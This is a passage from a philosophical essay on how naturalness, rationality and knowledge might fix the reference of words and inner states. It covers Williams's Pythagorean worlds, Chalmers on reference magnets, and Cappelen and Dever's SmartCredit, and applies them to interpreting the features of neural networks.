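The first definitions built up from physics look manageable. Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, starts with a simplified definition of a hydrogen atom as an electron in orbit around a proton. The definition of a water molecule combines two hydrogen atoms, an oxygen atom and the bonds between them. Defining *wooden* requires a far longer description of all the atoms and molecules that make up wood. Drobňák assumes that we could in principle continue in this way until we reach *human*.

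Williams has no idea what a microphysical definition of shoes, string or sealing wax would look like. A shoe may consist of leather, canvas or wood, and it is a shoe because of what people use it for, so a description of the particles in one shoe is little help in identifying another. Dogs vary less, but a definition listing every arrangement of particles that would count as a dog might never end. In *Reference Magnetism*, Azzouni (2017) points out that Williams goes further in the published version of the chapter, denying that there is any reason to think such definitions are possible. Azzouni adds that the same gap separates microphysics from the special sciences, such as biology and geology, and even from other branches of physics.

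If the definitions are infinitely long, we cannot compare their lengths. Defining *dog, or fox seen at dusk* takes a few more symbols than defining *dog*, but adding a few symbols to an infinite definition does not make it longer.

The best reply is that nobody needs to write out the definitions if they are finite. The only descriptions we have of permuted and gerrymandered rivals contain the description of the sensible interpretation and add something to it, so they are longer, whatever its length. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, accepts that this effectively answers the usual permutation arguments.

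But it is not a guarantee, because everyone may have missed a shorter description. Symmetries are the most likely source of trouble. In the algebra of complex numbers, swapping the two square roots of −1 keeps every true statement true, and neither root seems more natural than the other. Williams thinks we can perhaps live with indeterminacy in such remote cases. His main objection concerns a rival that does not start from the intended interpretation, so we cannot assume that its description is longer.

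### An interpretation in numbers

Williams directs this objection at global descriptivism, which says that the correct interpretation of our words must make our total theory true. He takes that theory to be the sum of our platitudes, the sentences that people find too obvious to question.

The rival comes from a method that the logician Leon Henkin used to prove that every consistent theory has a model. Williams illustrates it with a theory that has one predicate, "dog", and two sentences: "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog". The method runs as follows:

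1. Introduce a name for an example of each "something" claim. With the names "Fido" and "Betsy", we add "Fido is a dog" and "Betsy is not a dog".
2. Keep adding sentences, without contradiction, until the theory contains either each sentence of the language or its negation.
3. Group together any names that the theory treats as naming the same thing. Here "Fido" and "Betsy" each have a group to themselves.
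4. Treat the groups as the objects that the theory is about. Each name refers to its own group, and "dog" is true of a group if the theory calls the bearer of a name in it a dog.
5. Replace the groups with any other objects, one for one. We can use 0 for Fido's group and 1 for Betsy's.

On the resulting interpretation, "dog" is true only of the number 0. Both original sentences are then true, because 0 is a "dog" and 1 is not.

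Williams then applies the method to the total theory. He supposes that our platitudes leave open how many things there are, so that for some *n* we can add "There are exactly *n* things" without contradiction. The method gives an interpretation on which our names refer to numbers below *n* and our predicates apply to those numbers. One can specify this interpretation by listing the numbers that each predicate is true of. With 200 simple predicates and 1,000 objects, the list would have at most 200,000 entries. The real list would be far longer but still finite, and Williams calls its length *m*.

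The intended interpretation and the arithmetical one both make the whole total theory true, so they fit equally well, and Lewis's constraint favours whichever is shorter. The value of *m* does not depend on physics, because the list mentions only numbers, but the length of the intended interpretation does. We can imagine a world exactly like ours from the quarks up, except that its quarks consist of smaller particles. On Lewis's view, the perfectly natural properties there belong to the smaller particles, so the definition of every everyday property needs extra clauses. Another world could have a further layer below that, and so on without limit. People in all these worlds accept the same platitudes, so the arithmetical interpretation fits them all equally well. At some point in the series, the intended interpretation becomes longer than *m*, and from then on Lewis's constraint favours the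 arithmetical one.

Williams calls worlds like these Pythagorean. Their inhabitants behave just as we do, yet Lewis's constraint implies that their word "dog" does not mean *dog*. Williams claims only that the arithmetical interpretation would beat every sensible candidate, not that it would beat every candidate. He finds it incredible that what lies beneath the quarks could make this difference. We also cannot be sure that our own world is not Pythagorean, since *m* and the length of our everyday definitions are both enormous and we have no grounds for thinking that *m* is larger. This problem differs from the indeterminacy of reference that the permutation argument threatened, because here the constraint determinately excludes the correct interpretation.

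Drobňák replies that the arithmetical interpretation fits the platitudes whatever the physics, but Williams has not shown, as he claims to, that the interpretation's length is also independent of physics. An interpretation has a length only if we can define, in perfectly natural terms, what it assigns, so Williams has to say how to define the numbers.

He could treat some mathematical properties as perfectly natural. Drobňák objects that the lengths of the two interpretations' definitions would then be in different units, as if one high jumper's result were in centimetres and another's in inches. If the arithmetical interpretation takes 2,000 mathematical connectives and the intended one takes 2,500 microphysical connectives, we would need a conversion rate to say which is shorter, and nobody has one. Drobňák concludes that we should compare interpretations only when their definitions use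 the same perfectly natural properties.

The alternative is to define numbers in microphysical terms. Drobňák suggests doing this indirectly, by describing each number's role in a larger theory whose other terms have physical definitions. Each number's definition then includes the definitions of all those other terms. The intended interpretation is probably shorter, because it needs such definitions for only some of its contents, while the arithmetical interpretation needs them for everything it assigns.

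This reply weakens the suggestion that we might live in a Pythagorean world, but it may not remove Pythagorean worlds altogether. Drobňák does not consider that numbers can be defined using logic. Every definition in Lewis's canonical language uses logical words, and these are enough to say that a property has exactly two instances: some *x* and some *y* have it, *x* is not *y*, and nothing else has it. If we identify the number two with the property of having two instances, its definition has the same length in every world and uses only vocabulary that the rival interpretations share. This would make *m* larger but still fixed, which is all the argument needs. Drobňák could reply that the canonical language should not cover properties of properties, but he would need a reason for the restriction.

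It is also unclear how many theories the objection affects. Williams does not extend it to the convention-based theory of language, and philosophers who deny that Lewis was a global descriptivist can say that it does not apply to him. Networks may be more vulnerable to it than human speakers. Williams notes that one could apply global descriptivism to a language of thought by taking the total theory to be the sentences that a thinker stably accepts in that language. This is a natural model for a researcher who treats a network's features as words, since no conventions govern the features. Williams also warns that the problem arises when the world is complex and the language is simple. A classifier with a few hundred features has a simple language, so the list of numbers that interprets it is short, while the physical definition of *dog* is as long as it would be for a richer language.

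### The range of "everything"

Even if every predicate has the content we expect, the word "everything" may not. On one interpretation, "dog" means *dog* and "real number" means *real number*, but "everything" covers only part of what there is. By a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, we can choose a part that leaves out most of the real numbers but preserves the truth value of every sentence. Sud, in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, credits Williams with noticing that Lewis's constraint gives us no obvious way to rule this out, because the predicates stand for the same properties as they do on the expected interpretation.

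Sud concludes that anyone who uses naturalness to avoid indeterminacy should also accept that some meanings for logical words are more natural than others. A defender of Lewis could object that the smaller range is itself gerrymandered. Sud does not settle whether this should count against an interpretation in the same way as a gerrymandered predicate.

### How strong is the pull of naturalness?

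A critic can also grant that some properties are more natural than others but deny that this affects what words mean. The critic argues that the effect of naturalness on meaning is smaller than any amount one could name, and that the best explanation is that there is no effect.

The scoring rule for interpretations, *L* + *wM*, gives one way to see why. The higher *w* is, the more each misfit counts against an interpretation and the less naturalness matters. Suppose some speakers introduce the word "dorg" for anything that is either a dog or a certain teapot, and their use of it differs from our use of "dog" only for the teapot. Let the definition of *dorg* be *D* symbols longer than that of *dog*. Interpreting "dorg" as *dog* produces one misfit, which adds *w* to the score, so the word means what its inventors intended only if *w* is greater than *D*. The speakers could have made *D* as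 large as they liked by choosing a more elaborate exception. So if people can always give a word the meaning they stipulate, no finite *w* is large enough.

A defender of Lewis can answer in two ways. The first is to compare interpretations on fit and use length only to break exact ties. Even the weakest preference for naturalness then rules out permuted interpretations. But naturalness could then never outweigh a better fit, so the classifier's captions of dusk foxes could no longer count as mistakes.

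The other answer is to count a definition as stronger evidence than an ordinary use. An interpreter who takes "dorg" to mean *dog* makes its inventors wrong about their own definition, which is worse than making them wrong about one teapot. This allows *w* to be finite. The classifier has never defined a word, so the argument from stipulation puts no lower limit on *w* for it. But this also means that we lack, for networks, one source of evidence we have about the right value of *w* for people.

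Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, suggests that naturalness matters in cases similar to Newton's "mass", which a defender might cite as direct evidence of a pull, because it matters to the speakers. People who use the word "gold", for example, expect it to stand for a single kind of stuff, so when they learn that some of the yellow metal they have found is a different substance, they judge that it was never gold. Chalmers calls this weak reference magnetism. We expect "mass" to stand for something natural, "weight" less so, and "Canberra" hardly at all, and on this view that is why naturalness seems to matter more for some words than for others. He contrasts it with strong reference magnetism, on which naturalness constrains reference whatever speakers think about it and is the only outside constraint of this kind.

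Chalmers raises a dilemma for strong reference magnetism, based on cases where naturalness overrides other things speakers believe about a referent. Suppose the speakers learn all the relevant facts and reflect on them. If they agree that the word refers to the more natural candidate, as they do with "gold", then their own theory already includes the preference for natural referents, and a separate external constraint seems redundant. If they disagree, the view implies that they are wrong about their own words even when they know all the facts. Chalmers's example is that "Europe" might refer to a rectangle because rectangles are simpler than the shape on our maps. He thinks we should reject such a view if we can find a reasonable alternative, and he points out that the evidence for reference magnetism originally came from speakers' judgements.

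The best reply is again that naturalness only decides between interpretations that otherwise fit equally well. Putnam's argument shows that something outside a speaker's theory has to constrain reference, and naturalness could do that in this limited role. Chalmers answers that an outside constraint would need to settle the reference of only one word, "natural", because descriptions containing that word could settle the rest. He finds this odd. He thinks instead that many concepts get their content from their role in reasoning, and that consciousness may help fix the content of some of the most basic ones.

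He still gives naturalness a limited role in cases where a thinker's dispositions are incomplete or mistaken. His example is Kripke's problem about addition. A person who answers "5" to a sum of two large numbers may be adding badly, or may be correctly following a strange rule that agrees with addition for small numbers. The person's dispositions don't settle which description is right, and one reason to choose addition is that it is more natural.

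This limited role may be larger in a simple network than in a person. The classifier has no theory of dogs that includes a preference for natural kinds, and it cannot reflect on a case after learning the facts. Chalmers's main argument against strong reference magnetism therefore does not apply to it, because it has no reflective judgements for naturalness to overrule. Its dispositions also cover a narrow range of cases, which excludes foxes at dusk if nobody has tested it on them. It is harder to tell whether the argument applies to language models, because they can answer questions about imaginary cases, and it is unclear whether these answers are informed and reflective judgements.

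### Natural properties above physics

Kawczyński (2026), in *Biosemantics and Magnetism as Metametasemantic Theories*, accepts that naturalness picks out one interpretation as correct but objects that the choice of natural properties is often arbitrary. He prefers the philosopher Ruth Millikan's biosemantics, which grounds meaning in evolutionary biology. The claim he accepts is hard to reconcile with the arithmetical interpretation, or with the ties that Lewis expected. His objection raises a fair question about where the standard of naturalness should come from if fundamental physics does not supply it. Williams examines three ways of changing the standard.

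On one of them, which he calls macronaturalism, sciences other than physics also have perfectly natural properties. Following the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, its supporters say that such properties exist wherever there are laws, causes and real similarity, and that geology, biology and ecology have all three. If being a dog is perfectly natural, its definition has length 0 however many layers lie beneath the quarks, which blocks the argument for Pythagorean worlds.

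Williams thinks that treating biological properties as perfectly natural is too drastic, because it would revise our whole picture of what is fundamental to solve a local problem about meaning. Lewis's followers generally hold that perfectly natural properties can vary independently of one another. If biological properties are among them, two things could be alike in every physical respect even though only one of them is a dog. Species also have unclear boundaries, and if being a dog is a fundamental property, the vagueness would seem to be in the world and not just in our words.

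Macronaturalism would also leave many everyday words without short definitions, because shoes, string, cruelty and many of the actions our verbs describe do not belong to any natural science. If psychology supplies perfectly natural properties, then belief and desire may be fundamental, and so may reference if there is a science of meaning. This is a difficulty because Lewis hoped to explain these things in other terms.

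For a network, this repair means that an interpreter scores contents by how briefly they can be defined in the terms of the special sciences. *Dog* scores well, and *dog, or fox seen at dusk* scores badly. A feature labelled "shoe" needs a long definition, even if the network detects shoes as reliably as it detects dogs. A feature labelled "happiness" scores well only if psychology counts as one of those sciences. Relying on psychology may not trouble a researcher who wants accurate labels, but it does trouble a philosopher who wants to explain how a physical system can have contents at all.

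### Rankings without definitions

Another repair stops ranking properties by their definitions and takes it as a basic fact that some are more natural than others. This matches how people argue about examples, since we are confident that *green* is more natural than *grue* without comparing their definitions in physics. The repair also removes the need for a lowest level of reality, since there could be an endless series of ever more natural properties.

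An interpreter has to rank whole interpretations, and a ranking of properties may not provide enough information to do so. In Williams's example of "rock", "tree" and "human", each of the three interpretations loses to another on two words out of three. The earlier calculation favoured B only because it added up lengths. Other lengths that put the contents in the same order for every word make A the winner. Suppose the lengths under A, B and C are 1, 5 and 6 for "rock", 4, 2 and 3 for "tree", and 3, 7 and 2 for "human". The totals are then 8 for A, 14 for B and 11 for C. Someone who treats comparisons as basic has no such numbers to add up. They could say that *amounts* of naturalness are basic too, but Williams warns that the more structure a theory takes as basic, the more that counts against it.

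The cycle resembles a well-known problem about elections. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can meet four reasonable conditions: it works for every combination of rankings, it ranks one candidate above another whenever every voter does, it orders any two candidates based only on how voters order those two, and it doesn't let any single voter always get their way. Here the words are the voters and the interpretations are the candidates. Williams found it plausible that the result should respect unanimity and that no single word should dictate it, but he was unsure whether the other conditions make sense for interpretations. He later added to the note that Hansen and Morreau had taken up his suggestion and argue that a version of Arrow's theorem does cause trouble here.

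A ranking of contents by naturalness fails to settle the choice between two interpretations only when one does better on some words and worse on others. In the permuted captions about Rex and Tom, each name refers to a pet on either interpretation, and the predicate has a less natural content on the permuted one, so the sensible interpretation does at least as well on every word and better on one. Most researchers label features one at a time, and for a single feature a ranking is enough to choose *dog* over *dog, or fox seen at dusk*. To interpret thousands of features at once, they would sometimes have to accept a less natural content for one feature in return for a more natural content for another, and a ranking does not determine when that exchange is worthwhile.

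### Definitions in English

Williams's remaining repair still relies on definitions but changes the language we write them in. For any language *L*, we can measure how long a definition each content needs in *L*, then trade length against fit in the usual way. Lewis chose a language whose predicates stand for perfectly natural properties. An interpreter could instead choose English, in which *dog* and *shoe* are single words and *grue* needs a phrase. Williams calls this approach parochial, and he uses English as an extreme case to bring out the difficulties.

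The obvious objection is that English is an arbitrary choice. It is unclear why the meanings of everyone's words should depend on the English dictionary rather than the French or Mandarin one, or on English as it might have been. The account would also explain reference partly in terms of reference, since English includes words like "refers" and "true". And its predictions would sometimes be uninformative. We could use it to conclude that Newton's word "mass" referred to mass, but not to decide whether that was rest mass or relativistic mass.

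The parochial measure would get some other cases wrong. Suppose French speakers use "vert" for almost the same shades that English speakers call "green", but extend it a little further towards blue. We would say that "vert" has a slightly different meaning. But English has a single word for *green* and needs a phrase for the French range, so the measure pulls "vert" towards *green*. The word "that" creates the opposite problem by making definitions too easy. If an English speaker can use "that" to refer to the permuted counterpart of *green*, a permuted interpretation needs no long definitions and becomes as eligible as the sensible one.

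Williams also imagines the Ectoplasmians, who live in surroundings whose most important features have no names in English. It seems they could talk about their surroundings. But an interpreter who ranked contents by the length of their definitions in English would need a long definition for every such feature, and would have no reason to expect the right contents to rank highest.

The best reply appeals to what reference is supposed to explain. The philosopher Hartry Field once compared reference to chemical valence, an element's power to combine with others. A bare list of elements and numbers would not be an acceptable account of valence, because valence explains how substances behave. If reference explains something in a similar way, a theory that rests on the contents of a dictionary is no better than the list. Field later became less sure that reference has such a role. If it serves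 only to work out the truth conditions of sentences, as Davidson thought, an arbitrary list may be good enough. Williams thinks that a refined version of English could avoid several of the more specific objections, but that any choice of home language would still be open to the charge of arbitrariness.

Researchers who label features with English words already use something like the parochial measure. They prefer "dog" to a disjunction because English has a word for dogs. The case of "vert" shows how this could mislead them. A classifier might consistently apply a category that covers dogs and a few kinds of wolf. Scoring in English would label the category *dog* and count the wolves as errors, although the network may be correctly applying a slightly different concept. Similarly, a network trained on whale calls may respond to patterns that matter a great deal in its data but have no English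 names, and scoring in English would make all of them look gerrymandered.

Whether this matters depends on what the label is for. Any vocabulary that works will do for predicting when the gamekeeper's gate will open. But a researcher who says that the network acts as it does *because* a state represents dogs is offering an explanation. That explanation can hardly depend on English having a word for dogs, since the classifier would respond to the same photographs in the same way if it didn't. A scoring language drawn from the network's own features would avoid this mismatch, but then even "fruns" might count as simple for a strange enough network.

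Williams describes a way to rely less on eligibility when interpreting public words. An interpreter could begin with thoughts that already have detailed contents, and say that people follow a convention of accepting "That square is red" only when they believe, of that square, that it is red. This would exclude most permuted interpretations, because the belief itself concerns the square and redness. The approach could help with the words in a caption, whose readers have such beliefs. It does not help with the dog state, because that is the inner state whose content we are trying to settle. An interpreter who wants to avoid naturalness there needs some other constraint on the contents of inner states.

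## Can rationality or knowledge do the work of naturalness?

In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Williams argued that the correct interpretation of a thinker's inner states is the one that makes the thinker most rational. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, writing about AI systems, appeal to knowledge instead, preferring the account of content that would let people learn the most from using a system. Neither proposal starts by ranking properties by naturalness, but each still has to rule out gerrymandered contents.

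### Perception first, language last

In a summary of the book, also called *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021), Williams builds up contents in three layers, starting with perception and action. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms. The strip's function is to bend by a particular amount at a particular temperature, and for Williams this makes the bend represent that temperature. He treats human perception in roughly the same way. A perceptual state represents a round thing if its function is to occur in response to round things, and a state that controls movement represents the movement its function is to produce.

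Beliefs need a different account. Williams's imaginary subject, Sally, believes on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, but then it falls. Nothing in her has malfunctioned, yet the situation she believed in never existed, so it cannot have caused her belief. For this second layer, Williams adds facts about when evidence justifies a belief and when beliefs and desires justify an action, which he does not try to reduce to physics. On his account, the correct interpretation of the states between perception and action is the one that makes Sally most rational.

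Adam Pautz gives an example in his review of J. Robert G. Williams's *The Metaphysics of Representation*. Someone throws a rock at Sally and she steps aside. On the ordinary interpretation, she believes that the rock is coming towards her and wants to avoid it. On a perverse one, she believes that it is moving away, wants it to hit her, and thinks that stepping aside will make it turn round and do so. Both interpretations explain why she steps aside. But the perverse one has her wanting pain and ignoring what she sees, so Williams's theory rules it out.

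The last layer is public language. Conventions link sentences to beliefs, as in Lewis's theory, and words have the meanings assigned by the simplest theory that fits those sentences. Pautz notes that Williams measures this simplicity in the speaker's own inner language, so this layer still uses a measure related to the parochial one.

### Coherence and reasons

Whether this theory excludes strange contents depends on what "rational" means. In *Normative Reference Magnets* (2018), Williams distinguishes structural from substantive rationality. Structural rationality is coherence. On the Bayesian version, a person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and learning evidence *E* changes her degree of belief in a hypothesis *H* to *P*(*H* | *E*), the probability she previously gave *H* on the supposition that *E* is true. Her desires fit together as means and ends, and she does what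 she most wants among the things she thinks she can do. These rules apply whatever the beliefs and desires are about.

Grue shows why coherence is too weak. Suppose that Sally has examined 500 emeralds, all before the date in the definition of "grue", and all were green. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue both predict this with certainty. By Bayes's theorem,

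*P*(all grue | *E*) / *P*(all green | *E*) = *P*(all grue) / *P*(all green)

so the evidence leaves the ratio unchanged. If Sally started out thinking the grue hypothesis 1,000 times as likely, she will still think so after five million emeralds, and she will have been coherent throughout.

Substantive rationality is responding well to reasons, and it does depend on content. Williams gives the example of a person who does not care what happens to them on future Tuesdays. This attitude can be coherent, but there is no good reason for it. Similarly, if observing 500 green emeralds is a reason to believe that all emeralds are green but not that they are all grue, then Sally is more rational on an interpretation where she infers that they are green than on one where she infers that they are grue. Subjective Bayesians would reject that premise, because they think all coherent starting points are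 equally reasonable. On their view, Williams's theory does not exclude *grue*.

To explain why the emeralds support only one of the conclusions, Williams considers the principle, which he calls contentious, that the more natural a property is, the more reason there is to generalise about it. If the principle is true, natural properties are reference magnets after all, though only indirectly, as on Weatherson's reading of Lewis.

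Naturalness would also matter only for concepts that a thinker uses in certain ways, such as to generalise from observed cases. A philosopher who has the concept *grue* refuses to generalise from observed grue things to others. If her concept stood for a property that supports generalisation, her refusal would be unreasonable, so Williams's theory correctly gives her concept the less natural content. On Lewis's theory, it gets that content only if the better fit with her usage outweighs a general preference for natural contents.

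Substantive rationality also leaves more room for error than the version of charity that counts true beliefs and so favours *dog, or fox seen at dusk*. If Sally sees a fox in poor light and thinks the word she uses for dogs, the ordinary interpretation makes her belief false but reasonable, because the fox looks rather like a dog. Williams's theory therefore doesn't require reinterpreting it.

### Why "wrong" means wrong

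Moral wrongness is Williams's most detailed example. He supposes, for illustration, that an act is wrong if it violates Kant's categorical imperative, which roughly forbids acting in a way that one could not will as a general law. People in an imaginary place called Kantopia judge acts by this standard. People in another imaginary place, Utilitas, blame one another for failing to produce as much pleasure as possible. Each community has a concept, *W*, that plays the same role in its thinking. Judging that an act is *W* makes people blame whoever did it, unless there is an excuse, and judging that it is not *W* prevents them from blaming.

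Many philosophers think that if a Kantopian says it is *W* to kill one innocent person to save many, and a citizen of Utilitas denies it, they really disagree. If so, *W* must stand for the same property in both places. An interpreter who tried to make as many beliefs true as possible would not assign it the same property, because they would take *W* in Utilitas to stand for failing to maximise pleasure.

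Williams asks which content would make the link between *W* and blame reasonable. Sally judges that Harry's cheating in an exam was *W*, and blames him. She judges that his tactical voting was not *W*, and does not. Williams makes four assumptions about a person who responds well to reasons:

1. Judging that the cheating was wrong and unexcused makes them blame Harry.
2. Judging that it had some other feature does not directly make them blame him, unless that feature entails wrongness.
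3. Judging that the voting was not wrong stops them from blaming Harry.
4. Judging that it lacked some other feature does not directly stop them, unless wrongness entails that feature.

By the first two assumptions, wrongness is a suitable content for *W*, and any other suitable content has to entail it. Failing to maximise pleasure does not entail wrongness, so it is excluded even if Sally is a convinced utilitarian. The first two assumptions allow a narrower property, such as being deceptive out of self-interest, but the last two rule it out. An act that is not deceptive may be wrong in some other way, so judging that it was not deceptive is no reason to withhold blame. A suitable content must therefore both entail wrongness and be entailed by it, and only wrongness itself meets both conditions.

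The assumptions play the role that Lewis gave to naturalness, but they are claims about ethics. Williams argues that naturalness could not play this role. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson had proposed that moral theory is a serious science, so its basic properties are perfectly natural and words like "wrong" tend to refer to them. Williams imagines a community of egoists who think that the right act is always the one that best serves the agent's interests. Maximising self-interest may be a basic property in economics or psychology, in which case it is as natural as moral rightness and fits the egoists' beliefs better. Naturalness would then select it as the meaning of their word "right".

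The argument also assumes that an interpretation that makes sense of blame makes the person most rational overall. Williams defends this for a utilitarian who has reached her view by careful argument. Her theory is mistaken but reasonable, and it is reasonable for her to blame people on the basis of it. He contrasts her with Suzy, who moves directly from "this act fails to maximise pleasure" to "this act is *W*" and cannot give up that inference. The inference is unreasonable if *W* means wrongness, and her blame is unreasonable if *W* means failing to maximise pleasure. Williams accepts that Suzy's concept does not determinately stand for wrongness. He thinks that whether people with a thoroughly depraved moral code are like Suzy or like the utilitarian depends on disputed questions in moral theory.

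### Twisted concepts

The argument about blame does not apply to *dog*, which has no such link to a feeling, so the permutation problem arises again for Sally's descriptive concepts. In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) calls permuted interpretations of these concepts "twisted". Williams rejects them because Sally uses general concepts to explain what she observes, and the properties that a twisted interpretation assigns are not fit to appear in explanations. Under such an interpretation, she would therefore reason badly.

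Imogen Dickie, commenting on the book in the journal *Analysis*, replied with an imaginary case. Sally watches red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do so. In fact, a demon is hitting them about on a whim. The balls' colour doesn't explain their movements, so *red* is no better for explaining them than its twisted counterpart. Yet Sally's thoughts about the ball she is watching are surely about that ball.

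Williams answers that an explanation can be good without being true. A good explanation has to fit the data, be simple and use the right sort of properties. Sally's explanation does all this, and she believes it because the demon has given her misleading data. Dickie could object that redness is not the right sort of property in a world where it explains nothing. Williams therefore has to say that a property's fitness for explanation is the same in every world, and he offers naturalness as an example of something that does not vary.

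Williams also has to say why Sally may rely on such properties in a world where they mislead her. He borrows the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's view that a way of forming beliefs justifies them only if it is reliable in normal circumstances. He then counts a world as normal only if every property that is fit for explanation helps explain something there, so the demon's world is abnormal even for people who have always lived in it. The reply depends on this condition, which Williams defends mainly on the ground that it makes Sally's belief justified. It is less clear which circumstances are normal for a network. If every dog in a classifier's training photographs wears a collar, we would have to decide whether normal circumstances for the classifier include dogs without collars.

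Chalmers, another commentator, suggested that if parts of Sally's perceptual states already stand for spatial relations, her spatial concepts might inherit those contents, with no need for substantive rationality. Williams replies that his first layer assigns contents only to whole perceptual states. Suppose we extend it by saying that a part stands for *above* if its function is to occur when something is above something else. Now define a permuted relation, *twisted-above*, which holds between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) exactly when *x* is above *y*. Some pair of things stands in the *above* relation if and only if some pair stands in the *twisted-above* relation. So a part whose function is to respond to one also has the function of responding to the other, unless we use a finer-grained notion of function than Williams wants to assume.

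In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, Chalmers finds causal theories promising for perception but hopeless for concepts such as *democracy*. Theories that rely on interpretation do better with complex concepts, but leave rampant indeterminacy if we apply them to everything.

Williams's account is also weak on ordinary concepts. Pautz (2021), the third commentator, asks which principles of rationality could solve Kripke's problem of what makes "plus" stand for addition. Williams's argument about explanation does not obviously help, because addition is not an explanatory concept. Williams also has no special account of *cat*, *game* or *carburettor*. He expects the most rational interpretation of all Sally's states together to determine what these concepts mean. Presumably the same goes for *dog*, which leaves us with little to check for a single feature.

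### Does the inner mechanism matter?

Williams's book required a thinker to have a separate inner state for each of their core beliefs. This excluded Blockhead, an imaginary robot that behaves like a person by looking up every response in a giant table. Pautz objects that it also excludes a possible twin of one of our ancestors. The twin has the same experiences and behaviour as the ancestor, but his brain is a connectionist network without a separate state for each core belief. When the twin sees a tomato and reaches for it, he surely believes that something red and round is there.

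Pautz adds a case in which the inner words for red and green swap places throughout a person's brain for ten seconds. The person's experiences, behaviour and everything they would say stay the same. It seems absurd that they believe, for those ten seconds, that grass looks red. Pautz concludes that beliefs depend on facts nearer the surface, such as experience, behaviour and use of public language.

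Williams accepts the point about the twin and drops the requirement of a separate state for each belief. Instead, he thinks an interpreter should start from the kind of interpretation that suits the thinker's inner structure, and then choose the most rational interpretation of that kind. An interpretation of a thinker with language-like states must assign contents to their word-like parts, while a thinker who uses inner maps needs a different kind. He says he did not want to assume that octopuses, groups or future general AI all think in sentences. But he still holds that hidden facts matter, and he thinks a being with Sally's experiences and behaviour that worked by means of an enormous table would be "as dumb as a toaster".

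On this revised view, the permutation problem arises only for networks whose states have word-like parts, but the whole states of other networks may still have gerrymandered contents.

Pautz and Williams also disagree about whether thought always comes before language. Pautz thinks no normal human without a language could believe that there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth. He proposes that a person can have such beliefs by understanding and accepting a public sentence that means the same thing. Williams sees no limit in principle on the numbers a creature could think about without language. He imagines a creature without language that remembers each sheep entering a pen and shuts the gate after the eleventh, and argues that with a vastly better memory it could think about much larger numbers.

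### What a credit score means

Williams's standards of rationality come from human beings. In his summary of the book, he says that predictions about an alien mind would need a theory of alien rationality, or a theory of rationality free of human assumptions, and that neither is readily available. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) find a similar human bias in existing theories of content and suggest how to remove it.

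Cappelen and Dever imagine a network called SmartCredit, which rates a woman called Lucie a high credit risk, so her bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie wants to know what makes the output mean that she is a high credit risk. The bank shows her the calculations, which do not help. Cappelen and Dever think she is looking in the wrong place, as if she were examining the threads in a banknote to find out why it is valuable. They favour externalism, the view that content depends partly on a system's history and surroundings.

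Existing externalist theories, though, describe humans. On one of them, a man's visual experience represents a snake because recognising snakes helped his ancestors to survive, but a program has no such ancestors. On Saul Kripke's theory, people give something a name, and later speakers refer to it by intending to use the name as earlier speakers did. SmartCredit has never pointed at anything or intended to refer to anything. Cappelen and Dever propose abstracting from the human details while keeping the general pattern, and suggest that training plays the role of the initial naming. Programmers label past cases as high or low risk, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. On this view, the outputs are about high risk because the labels were.

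This does not by itself exclude gerrymandered contents. Suppose a programmer wrongly labels three people, A, B and C, as high risk. The outputs might stand for *high risk*, or for *high risk, or one of A, B and C*. Cappelen and Dever consider two rules. On one, the content depends on the property the labelled cases actually share, which seems to favour the second content. On the other, it depends on what the programmer meant, which favours the first.

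The way engineers score the network during training can also affect which property a theory assigns to its outputs. Cappelen and Dever compare two common scoring rules for a network that gives a risky borrower only a 0.01 probability of being high risk. If that estimate falls to 0.001, the penalty on the Brier score rises from 1.9602 to 1.996, or less than 2 per cent, while the log-loss penalty rises from 2 to 3, or 50 per cent. They then imagine that SmartCredit makes extreme errors about bitcoin speculators. If outputs stand for the simplest property with a reliably low Brier score, the theory might assign them *high risk*, while the same theory with log-loss might assign them *high risk, or a bitcoin speculator*.

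To choose between such theories, Cappelen and Dever adapt the philosopher Timothy Williamson's idea that interpretation should maximise knowledge. In Williamson's example, Alex believes he can read character from faces. He looks at Bea and wrongly concludes that she has three traits. By chance, Ceres, a stranger in New Zealand, has all three. Taking Alex's "she" to mean Ceres would make more of his beliefs true, but those beliefs would be lucky guesses. If "she" means Bea, he at least knows that she is in front of him.

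Williamson's rule concerns the thinker's knowledge. Cappelen and Dever replace this with the interpreter's knowledge, because people assign contents to AI systems to learn from them. If many of a bank's customers speculate in bitcoin, *high risk* would often be false of the customers SmartCredit flags, so the disjunctive content may give the bank more knowledge. If few do, *high risk* may be better because it is more informative. The bank's lending policy also matters, because only *high risk* gives it a good reason to turn Lucie down.

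The proposal does not fully replace naturalness, because knowledge chooses between the two theories in the bitcoin example only after each has relied on some standard of simplicity. Both theories select the *simplest* property that scores well, so a coined word for *high risk, or a bitcoin speculator* could change the result, just as "fruns" shortened the permuted theory.

The content then also depends on the users' needs. Identical copies of SmartCredit at two banks might produce outputs with different meanings because the banks have different customers. This may be acceptable for a tool's output, but it doesn't suit a safety researcher, who wants to know what a system represents as true, whether or not the answer is useful to anyone.

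Cappelen and Dever also leave the contents of internal states for later work. Their account applies easily to a probe, whose output means *dog* because researchers trained it on photographs they had labelled "dog". But the direction the probe reads may not have the same content as the probe's output.

### What each account needs from a network

The image classifier has something like perception in Williams's sense. If a bent metal strip can represent a temperature, the dog state can presumably represent whatever its function is to respond to. But the classifier's training included no foxes at dusk, so it is unclear whether that function is to respond only to dogs or also to foxes at dusk. Rationality cannot settle this if the dog state belongs to the first layer of Williams's account, because function alone determines what states in that layer represent.

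We could move the dog state into the second layer by treating it as a belief based on earlier states that represent fur, ears and shape. *Dog* would then have the advantage it had for Sally, since confusing a fox with a dog in bad light is a reasonable mistake. But the earlier states would already need to have contents, and the step from them to the dog state would need to count as a response to reasons. Both are open to doubt in a system that applies the same fixed weights to every photograph. The classifier also has no evident desires, so nothing would make printing "dog" reasonable. It may not know anything either, which would be a problem for Williamson's rule but not for Cappelen and Dever's, which concerns the knowledge of the classifier's users.

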